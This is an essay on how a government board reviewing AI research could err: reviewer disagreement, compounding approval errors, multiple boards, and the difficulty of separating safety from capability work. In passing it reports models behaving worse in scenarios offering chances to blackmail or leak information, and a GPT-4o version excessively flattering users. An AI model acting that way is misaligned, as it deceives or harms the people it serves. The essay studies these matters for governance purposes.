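Choosing better reviewers might not help much. Specialists in an application's field disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or received the most complicated applications. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from lasting differences between reviewers, such as consistent harshness, so retraining harsh reviewers would achieve little. More thorough reviews reduced disagreement by about 6%.

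Some funders report better results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among experts who independently scored applications to a European Union research program. This may be partly because the applications were generally strong. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers can agree closely without being able to tell the proposals apart. Hesselberg and colleagues found this at one Norwegian funder, where reviewers' scores were the closest together of the four funders and also the least reliable.

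### One study plan, many ethics committees

For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same trial plan to 12 British ethics committees without telling members that other committees had it. The trial would compare continuing premature babies' milk feeds during blood transfusions with pausing them, both common practices. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the plan and three refused, all because of the opt-out. One of the three called it "recruitment without consent". Another accepted that some studies could justify an opt-out, but not this one.

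England's research authority has run similar exercises, although these committees knew they were taking part. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes a trial of Chinese herbal medicine that went to 15 committees. Nine asked for changes and six refused approval. They raised 130 different points, only eight of which came up in more than half of the reviews. A study of sleeping boxes for babies went to 20 committees, and 15 asked for changes while five refused approval. The committees couldn't question the researchers, which probably led to more refusals than usual.

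American institutional review boards have differed over which procedure to use for the same study. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one study through 14 boards. Twelve used expedited review and two held a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent from participants.

The three committees that rejected the trial on premature babies understood what it would do but objected to the form of consent. More data about babies might not have settled that objection. An AI board would have similar disputes over words such as "significantly" in the draft treaty's definition of restricted research. Two reviewers could expect the same gain from the checklist method and still disagree about whether it was big enough to justify forbidding the method. A law could settle some of these disputes by setting a numerical threshold,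 if someone could measure the gain.

A single national board would prevent committees from reaching conflicting decisions on the same proposal. It would also hide how arbitrary those decisions were, because nobody would see a second one. The board could measure the arbitrariness by sending a sample of proposals to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did with papers.

### Agreement and accuracy

If every proposal has a right answer, one panel is wrong whenever two panels disagree, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two panels disagreed 203 times across 1,764 decisions, so at least 11.5% of the decisions were wrong, unless some papers were so borderline that neither decision was wrong. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) similarly derives a minimum false positive rate from how well reviewers agree.

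Reviewers who agree with each other can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references, and so would always agree but choose badly. Members of an AI board might likewise approve a dangerous proposal unanimously because they all believe that its kind of method never works on large models.

To test reviewers' accuracy, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations that the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, and a weak but real correlation of 0.22 among rejected ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact, and for accepted papers the correlation between those answers and citations was only 0.16.

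Citations are a crude measure of influence, and the accepted papers had all scored well, which makes a correlation between scores and citations harder to detect. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than influential ones. An AI board could safely ignore most methods that don't work, but it would have to recognize the few that make models much more capable.

### Predicting the result

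Since 2025 several studies have tested how well experts predict research results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts pairs of ideas from published AI research and asked which had performed better. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair, and their majority choice was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were known, averaged 60%.

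Individual experts matched their group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. The chance figure is that high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

An AI system that Wen and colleagues trained on the results of earlier research got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. On the 45 pairs, the system got only seven more right than the experts did, so the comparison is less decisive than the percentages make it seem. General-purpose models did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models trained for this task could beat the leading general-purpose ones.

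Newer general-purpose models are considerably better at a related task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to programs for eight standard tasks, then tested how well five models could predict the effects. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. It predicted the size of the change less accurately, with a squared correlation of 0.49 between predicted and actual changes. The squared correlation varied by task, from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

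All five models underestimated the largest changes. On average, Opus 5.5 predicted about 60% of the actual change. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will stay closer to the average, so this doesn't mean the model was too timid. In fact, the figures imply that when it predicted a change, the real one was about 80% as large on average. Even a board with excellent reviewers would tend to underestimate the biggest breakthroughs, which are the results it most needs to foresee.

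Bansal and colleagues also gave the models an advantage, because each prediction was about the same task and program the experiment would use. The board considering the checklist method would have results from a small model and need to predict the method's effect on a model ten times larger.

Experts may be able to tell which of their predictions are reliable. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well human experts and AI models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of how confident they were.

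If this is also true of AI research, a board should ask its reviewers how predictable they think the result is. It could decide the predictable cases quickly and ask for a small, closely monitored experiment in the others. Some NeurIPS committees were unanimous yet contradicted each other, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on reviewers' confidence.

### Stanford's review of AI proposals

Reviewers can sometimes improve a project without predicting its results. Stanford University tried this with its Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated in 2021 after a year of use in a large AI grant program. Applicants wrote a statement describing the risks their work posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of professors from several disciplines then discussed the statement with them and asked for improvements. Applicants received the money only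 after finishing the process.

The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in planning the research, dual use, and whether datasets represented the population. In a survey, 58% of researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, but few people answered, so the true figure could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the process again.

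These are the researchers' own opinions, and the evaluation did not measure whether the projects became less risky. The common concerns are also weak evidence about whether the panel could have recognized a dangerous gain in general capability. But the review shows that AI researchers will accept questions about social harm before they get funding, and that many will change their plans. For the checklist method, a similar panel might suggest keeping the training code private or testing whether the model also becomes better at following harmful instructions. The panel could make either suggestion without knowing how well the method will work.

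A company that pays for its own research has less reason to cooperate than a professor waiting for a grant. The process also works best when a project can be made safer without losing its purpose, which may not be possible if the danger is that the method will work.

### Why drug regulators lean towards refusal

When the evidence is unclear, reviewers' decisions depend partly on which mistake they would rather make. Drug regulators have a reason to prefer wrongly rejecting a drug to wrongly approving one, because the victims of a wrong rejection are harder to identify. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find a case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about its approvals were too frequent to count.

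Suppose a false approval and a false refusal do equal harm to the public, but officials expect nine times as much blame for a false approval. Under the threshold formula, they will block any proposal with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, when the right cutoff is 50%. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, this protects the officials from blame but nearly doubles the number of mistakes, from 15 to 28.

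Carpenter and Ezell note in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a regulator's standard for releasing a product is likely to be higher than the company's own. One benefit is that companies test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since most of their future profits depend on drugs it has not yet approved.

The FDA has been less cautious when the people harmed by delay were easy to see. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which patient groups had supported, although none of the 11 outside advisers who voted had found the main evidence convincing.

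Committees that review research are less inclined to refuse. In ordinary practice, Dutch and British ethics committees usually approve studies in the end. They show caution mostly by asking for changes, which take researchers time to make but rarely stop a project.

### Which way would an AI board lean?

An AI board could plausibly be even more cautious than the FDA. A government would probably create it because people feared a catastrophe, and no official would want to have approved the research that led to one. The benefits of blocked research would also be hard to show.

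An AI company that had to cancel a project could tell Congress how much it had lost and that a Chinese competitor was about to do the same work. Drug companies are powerful too, and the FDA has often been strict with them. But it helped the FDA that people remembered the Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters, while an AI board would have to refuse work because of a disaster that had never happened.

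Drug reviewers also know much more than an AI review board would about the harms they are looking for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which scientists have studied so thoroughly that reviewers can estimate its likelihood from trial data. The worst harms that people fear from AI have no such record, so a company could dismiss the board's concerns as speculation, and the board would struggle to answer with a probability. Carpenter (2024) asks in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* whether companies might come to dominate an AI regulator, but the question is still open.

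If officials feared the companies more than an accident, the same formula would favour approval. If a false refusal brought nine times as much blame as a false approval, they would block a proposal only if it was more than 90% likely to be harmful. No score in the example meets that threshold, because even among the proposals that scored 5, two in nine were harmless. The board would approve all 100 proposals, including the 20 it should have blocked.

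The board could also be stricter with some applicants than with others. A university team might have no lobbyists and attract little public attention, so officials could refuse its experiment with almost no consequences for themselves. They would have to think harder before refusing one of the largest AI companies. Since those companies have most of the computing power, the board might be strictest with the applicants least able to build a dangerous system.

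An AI board's strictness would probably also change over time. After a few years without a serious accident, the board would be under pressure to relax its rules, as the recombinant DNA committee did, even though evidence about AI goes out of date much faster than evidence about recombinant DNA. After a serious accident, officials would have strong reasons to refuse almost all proposals for a while, including research into what had gone wrong.

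## How do small approval errors add up over many decisions?

Even excellent reviewers would occasionally approve a dangerous project, and the more dangerous projects a board considers, the more likely it is to approve at least one. Nobody has measured how often an AI review board would make this mistake, so the error rates and caseloads in the following calculations are illustrative.

### One mistake among many

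Let *p* be the chance that the board approves a dangerous proposal, and *n* the number of dangerous proposals it considers. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the board blocks every dangerous proposal with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and the board considers 100 dangerous proposals, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

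| Chance of approving each dangerous proposal | 10 dangerous proposals | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of approving at least one of 100 dangerous proposals below 5%, the board could wrongly approve only about one in 1,950. It would struggle to show that its error rate was this low, because officials testing the reviewers with fake dangerous proposals would need to see them block about 5,800 in a row to be 95% confident.

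### Most refusals would be mistakes

Dangerous proposals are probably rare, which makes a board's refusals less reliable than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous and a board judges 90% of each kind correctly. It refuses 18 of the dangerous proposals and approves 2, but it also refuses 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

The review reduces the share of dangerous projects from one in 50 submitted to about one in 440 approved. But 98 of the board's 116 refusals are wrong. Its critics could find dozens of researchers with a fair complaint, while the two false approvals might go unnoticed for years. The overall success rate is also a poor guide to the board's value, because officials who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

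Much better reviewers would reduce both problems but not eliminate them. If the board were right 99% of the time, it would refuse about 10 harmless projects and 20 dangerous ones, so a third of its refusals would still be wrong. It would also have an 18% chance of approving at least one dangerous project.

### Trying again

Refused applicants can often revise a proposal and apply again. If a dangerous project has a 10% chance of approval at each hearing and the hearings are independent, its chance of approval within five hearings is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If every refused team applied up to five times, about 8 of the 20 dangerous projects would go ahead instead of 2.

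Forbidding second attempts would keep many harmless projects from going ahead, though. A second hearing would cut the number of harmless projects still refused from 98 to about 10, while raising the number of dangerous projects approved only from 2 to about 4. A third hearing would still approve more harmless projects than dangerous ones. From the fourth hearing on, more dangerous projects than harmless ones would be approved, because only about one harmless project would be left.

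Real hearings wouldn't be independent. Reviewers who remember why they refused a project may well refuse it again, which would make the 41% figure too high. But applicants who receive written reasons learn what the reviewers objected to, and can change the description without changing the experiment. A board could limit this by giving reviewers the earlier file and requiring new evidence before a new hearing.

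### More than one board

A government could add a second board, but the effect depends on whether a project needs approval from both or only from one. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analyzed this choice for economic organizations. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one office and then from a second. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, and one acceptance is enough. If the reviewers are equally strict in both systems, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

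The table compares several such rules on the same 1,000 proposals. Each board is wrong 10% of the time about each kind of proposal, and the boards' errors are independent.

| Rule | False approval rate | False refusal rate | Dangerous projects approved, of 20 | Harmless projects refused, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One board | 10% | 10% | 2 | 98 |
| Two boards, both must approve | 1% | 19% | 0.2 | 186 |
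| Two boards, either can approve | 19% | 1% | 3.8 | 10 |
| Three boards, majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.6 | 27 |
| Ten boards, any one can approve | 65% | Almost 0% | 13 | 0 |

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives general formulas for approval by several reviewers. If each reviewer independently approves a bad project with probability *p*, the project passes with probability *p*ⁿ when all *n* must approve it, and 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ when any one of them can. The second is the compounding formula, with *n* counting reviewers instead of proposals.

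Requiring a majority of three boards to approve a project leads to fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single board. Sah and Stiglitz found that a committee should require more votes when more of the projects are bad or the bad ones do more harm. With the figures in the table, requiring all three boards to approve is better than requiring a majority only if a dangerous project does more than 441 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. If a false approval could be catastrophic, the ratio is far higher, and unanimity is worth refusing about 266 harmless projects.

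These gains require more reviewing. If two boards must both approve a project, the second has to review the 884 that the first accepted, so total reviews rise from 1,000 to 1,884. Three boards working at the same time need 3,000. The boards could instead work in turn and skip proposals already decided, but applicants would wait longer. In principle, enough reviewers could eliminate errors almost entirely. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compares this to an engineering theorem about building a reliable system from unreliable parts. Perfect reliability would take infinitely many parts and therefore, in economic terms, an infinite cost.

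Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the system they work in. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, firms in a polyarchy choose stricter standards than offices in a hierarchy. No one rechecks what a firm accepts, as a second office would in a hierarchy, and some of the projects a firm sees have already been rejected by another firm. The real difference between the two-board rules is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

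### Ten countries and the unilateralist's curse

National boards are likely to resemble the last row of the table. If a company can move a project abroad, or if the results will be available everywhere once one country allows the work, a dangerous project needs approval from only the most lenient of ten boards. With each board wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one approves the project is 65%.

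*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem, which arises when each of several people or governments can take an action alone that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone and their estimates of the action's value are right on average, the action happens if just the most optimistic of them favors it, and in a larger group that person or government is likely to be more optimistic. In one of the paper's examples, an action has a true value of −1 and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single decision-maker would wrongly act about 16% of the time, but with four, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

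The unilateralist's curse arises even when no government is selfish, and governments that also hope to overtake their rivals would approve even more projects. Bostrom and colleagues point out that having researchers obey their own country's law only moves the problem to the level of nations, because the country that thinks best of a project is the most likely to permit it.

Countries could easily disagree in good faith. *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments restrict AI research, imagines a Chinese company that gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning on the job. This could have huge economic value, but the case for a model's safety rests on tests before release, and those tests would be less reliable if the model picked up new abilities afterwards. Boards that weighed growth against testing differently might reach opposite verdicts on the same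 evidence.

One remedy is for each decision-maker to be stricter. In another version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. If there are two decision-makers, each should act only when the estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only when it is above 1. This works without communication, but every country has to know roughly how many others could approve the same project and trust them to be stricter too.

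A vote would work better if countries respected the result. If six of the ten boards had to agree, the chance of a false approval would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. Even letting one board decide for everyone would lower it to 10%, however the countries chose that board. But a country might take part in the vote while intending to go ahead if it loses.

Giving every country a veto would create the opposite error. If all ten boards had to approve, a harmless project would have a 65% chance of being refused, because one mistaken board could stop it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

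A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that the historical record favors people who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries would have stopped. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies were so deferential to authority that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

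The objection is a good reason not to let one cautious country veto ordinary research. It is weaker for research that could do irreversible harm, because later successes by other mavericks wouldn't undo the harm. The curse might once have helped by offsetting too much deference, but the AI industry doesn't seem too deferential, so that benefit probably doesn't apply to it.

### A wrong approval is harder to undo

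A board can correct a false refusal by letting the project start a year late, but it can't undo a false approval once the researchers have published a method, because other people will have read it, copied the code and perhaps built on it. Even people who haven't seen the details will know that the approach works. At two false approvals a year, 20 dangerous results would be in circulation after ten years, even if the board eventually recognized every mistake.

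Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates progress in algorithms as "almost impossible" to reverse. The wide spread of AI chips is difficult to reverse, but less so, because officials can look for the chips. A finished model is closer to an algorithm in this respect, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and nobody knows how to prove to another government that a developer has deleted them all. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may also run on just a few.

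The draft treaty tries to contain the most dangerous knowledge by forbidding people to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. That helps only if officials classify the research correctly before it spreads. If they first permit research under monitoring and prohibit it two years later, researchers must stop, but everyone who followed the work still knows the results.

### Harmless results that combine

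A board could judge every proposal correctly by its own standard and still allow something dangerous, because it reviews projects one at a time. Suppose it ignores any method that cuts training compute by 10% or less. If developers combine 22 methods that each save 10%, and the savings multiply, they need only 0.9²², or about a tenth, of the original compute. A model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times the draft treaty's limit, would then fall just within it.

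Methods often overlap, so the real saving would be smaller. But Scher and colleagues estimate that progress has historically cut the compute needed about threefold each year, and only ten or eleven savings of this size would produce that reduction. If the checklist method were one of them, a reviewer could correctly say that it made no significant difference by itself.

Different kinds of results can also make each other more dangerous. One team might find a way to train models with less compute, and another might learn to train a model across many small, separate groups of chips. Inspectors could cope with the first method alone because large training runs would still need large clusters, and with the second alone because a dangerous model would still need an enormous number of chips. Together, the two methods might let someone train such a model on equipment that nobody monitors. Barnett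 describes several of these interactions and warns that governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters if training needed less compute.

People can also assemble a secret from its parts. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works, which probably only four governments knew, and published it. They believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than publishing the information would.

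The number of possible combinations of projects grows much faster than the number of projects. The 884 approved projects in the earlier example form about 390,000 pairs. If one pair in a million were dangerous, the chance that the board had approved at least one dangerous pair would be about 32%. Reviewers could compare each new proposal with recent approvals on related subjects, and AI could help with the search, but many useful combinations come from subjects that nobody had thought were related.

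### How realistic is the arithmetic?

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. If boards tend to make the same errors, a dangerous project is less likely to be approved in at least one country, but requiring approval from a second board also helps less. Suppose that 10% of dangerous projects look harmless to every reviewer, and that every reviewer recognizes the rest. Each board would still have a false approval rate of 10%, but the share of dangerous projects approved by at least one of ten national boards would be 10% instead of 65%. Requiring a second board's approval would stop none of the dangerous projects that the first had approved.

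The paired NeurIPS committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but far from always, so real boards probably fall between these extremes. Boards that all used the same AI system to screen proposals would be closer to making identical mistakes. Majority voting would then help much less, because it corrects errors only when voters' biases are at least partly independent.

A board that wrongly approves 1% of dangerous proposals will approve an average of one in every 100, whether or not its errors are correlated. Correlated errors make it more likely that the board makes no mistakes, but when it does make one, it may make many. For example, if reviewers share a misconception about a type of method, they could approve every dangerous proposal that uses it.

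The arithmetic also treats every false approval as equally serious, though most might do little damage. Many wrongly approved ideas will fail on large models, and others will only bring forward an improvement that was already coming. A few ideas matter far more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If one false approval in 50 did serious harm, a board that made two a year would face a risk of about 4% a year, or 33% over ten years. The risk could be higher still, because reviewers seem to be worse at recognizing very influential work than at spotting weak work, so a disproportionate share of their false approvals may be serious ones.

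Refusing a project may also achieve less than the formulas imply. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first told nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. If several AI laboratories are close to the same method, refusing one project might delay the method by only a few months, so a false approval would do less damage.

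A board can also learn from its mistakes. If it started with two false approvals a year and halved the number every year, it would make about four over ten years instead of 20. The draft treaty allows for this by letting officials redraw the categories of restricted research when conditions change. But the board must first discover that an approval was wrong. Barnett warns that nobody can currently identify the points of no return in advance, so governments may recognize one only after passing it.

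Revoking permission works best before the results leave the company. If monitoring exposed 80% of dangerous projects in time, the two false approvals per 1,000 proposals would leave an average of 0.4 undetected. To catch them in time, the board would need to see the results of each stage before the team published them or used them in other models. The board could also track the total growth in AI capability. This would show the combined effect of small gains it had missed in individual reviews, though probably not which approvals had caused it.

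## Can safety research be told apart from capability research?

A board that restricts capability research but lets safety research continue has to tell the two apart. Some applicants may mislabel their work on purpose, but this would be hard even if everyone were honest, because researchers often can't say which kind of work they are doing.

### Purpose, method and effect

A board could classify a project by what the researchers hope to achieve, what they plan to do, or what is likely to result.

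Purpose is the easiest criterion for a review board to ask about, since applicants can explain their aims. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes close to a purpose test by letting researchers modify an advanced model to remove a dangerous trait. But other people can use the results for something else, even when the researchers' aim is sincere.

A board that classifies research by its method might restrict new ways of training general models but not work that only examines existing ones. Inspectors can check methods by comparing code and compute records with the application, but they can't check motives this way. However, many techniques are useful for both safety and capability research. The code for the checklist method, for example, is the same whether the checklist item is "do not delete any files" or "make the program run faster".

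The likely effect of the research matters most, because a capability is just as dangerous if someone discovers it by accident. The draft treaty judges general training methods by their likely effect. That requires a forecast, however, and the five-person panels that tried to predict which AI research ideas would work did no better than chance.

These tests can give three different answers about the same project. The best-known example is the research that taught chatbots to follow instructions.

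### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding good performance, which somebody has to define in a form a computer can score. This is easy for a video game with points but hard for scrambling an egg. If the reward is badly designed, the system may earn it without doing what anyone wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns the reward from people instead.

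Their software showed a person two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the person's choices. The system then trained to earn as much predicted reward as possible, while people compared new clips and the reward model kept improving. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

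*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂)

If the model assigns two clips of behaviour equal rewards, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first clip's reward is one point higher, the prediction rises to 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the choices people made. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to specify with a formula.

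A review board in 2017 could have reached different decisions about the research in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", depending on whether it judged purpose, method or effect. The paper cited concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, so a board judging by purpose could have approved the work as safety research. But the paper also said that solving the problem would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do. A board judging by method might have restricted the work because it was a general technique for training AI systems. A board judging by effect would have had little reason to worry, since the technique was applied to simulated robots and old Atari games.

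Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team used the technique on the language model GPT-3. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion. When both versions had 175 billion, people preferred the one trained with human feedback 85% of the time. OpenAI says in its announcement of ChatGPT that it trained the chatbot with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

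Whether this was a gain in capability depends on the definition of capability. The small model didn't contain more knowledge than the large one, and human feedback mostly made existing knowledge easier to use. But customers pay for what they can get a model to do, and by that measure the training added more capability than a hundredfold increase in size. A board would have to choose a definition before it could classify the work, and people could disagree about the definition even if they agreed on every fact about the experiment.

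It is also unclear how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success. The chatbot was free and easy to use, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. Training on examples of good conversations might have worked nearly as well, and other companies would probably have tried human feedback before long. The 2017 research therefore advanced capabilities only by the time it saved, which might be a few months or much less. Nobody can measure that even now, and a board would have had to estimate it in advance.

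### An interpretability result that changed model design

A suspicious board might have looked closely at human feedback because it is a way of training models. Interpretability seems safer because it only studies what is already in a model. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", components of a language model that find an earlier use of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a story mentions Maria Lopez and later says "Maria", an induction head makes "Lopez" more likely to come next. Olsson's team argued that this simple mechanism explains much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

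By December, other researchers had used the idea to design a better model. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) worked on state space models, which keep a running summary of a text instead of comparing every word with every earlier one. These models need less computation to process long texts, but they were worse at language than transformers. To find out why, the team gave them small artificial tasks based on induction heads. In one, the model had to recall the symbol that had followed a marker earlier in the sequence. Two existing designs got 35.6% and 6.8% right, while a model with attention, the transformer's mechanism for comparing words, got everything right.

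Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering particular items and comparing them, so they built a new component, H3, to do both, and it solved the task perfectly. A small language model that combined H3 with two attention layers beat a transformer of similar size at predicting real text, with a perplexity of 19.6 against 20.6 (lower is better). Such hybrids could also generate text 2.4 times faster than transformers. Three years later, researchers were still using a related recall task to test new designs with little compute, according to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025).

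The gain was modest, and the largest model the team trained had only 2.7 billion parameters. But a reviewer reading Olsson's plan would have found no new training method or model design, and no sign that the work would help anyone build one.

The benefit to safety has been slower to appear. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites H3 as an example of interpretability leading to better models, but says the field has not come close to making AI safer. Potts is an enthusiast for interpretability, which makes this admission more convincing. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behavior, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model.

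### The Safetywashing study

If a project raises a model's safety scores but not its general ability, the board could reasonably call it safety research. This works only if safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure something other than general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether they do. The title means presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

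The researchers began with 26 chat models, all far weaker than today's, and collected each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. The researchers used it as a general capability score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

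For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, −100% means one reverses the other, and near zero means they are unrelated. Higher scores always mean safer behavior, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
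|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | It answers very hard science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| GCG | It resists "jailbreaks", here computer-generated text designed to defeat its safeguards | −28% |
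| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinions | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them at around 80% measures little that they don't. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities, and a company could expect to improve its scores on those just by training a larger model.

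The result sometimes depended on small details of the test. A well-calibrated model is confident only when it is likely to be right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The two differ because the Brier score also penalizes a model for being wrong. For example, a model that is right half the time with 50% confidence and one that is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence are both perfectly calibrated, but on a yes-or-no question their average Brier penalties are 0.25 and 0.09.

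Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure these correlations instead of relying on verbal arguments about which fields count as safety. They noticed that people often assume work is safety research because a safety team did it. Their companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advises researchers to focus on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves.

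That is sensible advice about where to put effort, but it doesn't help a board judge whether a safety project would also make models more capable. A high correlation shows only that more capable models tend to score better on a safety test. Teaching a model to avoid 800 common misconceptions might raise its TruthfulQA score without improving its programming. The study is more useful for judging a safety project's benefit, which is smaller if the problem would have disappeared anyway, than for judging its side effects.

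The sample was also small, at 26 models. Two unrelated rankings of that many models would show a correlation stronger than 39%, positive or negative, about one time in 20. The correlations near 80% are therefore unlikely to be chance, but the −28% for resisting jailbreaks could easily be chance.

### What later studies found

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge tended to be better at completing customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44).

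They also found that a small sample can easily mislead. Early results from seven models suggested a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The choice of metric also mattered. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's behavior are unsafe, and a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score. That score rose strongly with general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognized hardly did.

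Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge partly with GPQA. Its creators intended the test for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and Ren and colleagues had examined it as a safety benchmark two years earlier. Researchers now treat the same questions as an ordinary measure of capability.

Other work suggests that safety is several quantities rather than one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models in similar orders, while safety tests with the same label often didn't. The safety tests may still be sound, since "safety" can cover several unrelated qualities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm. A board that wanted to compare one safety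 score with one capability score would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of safety.

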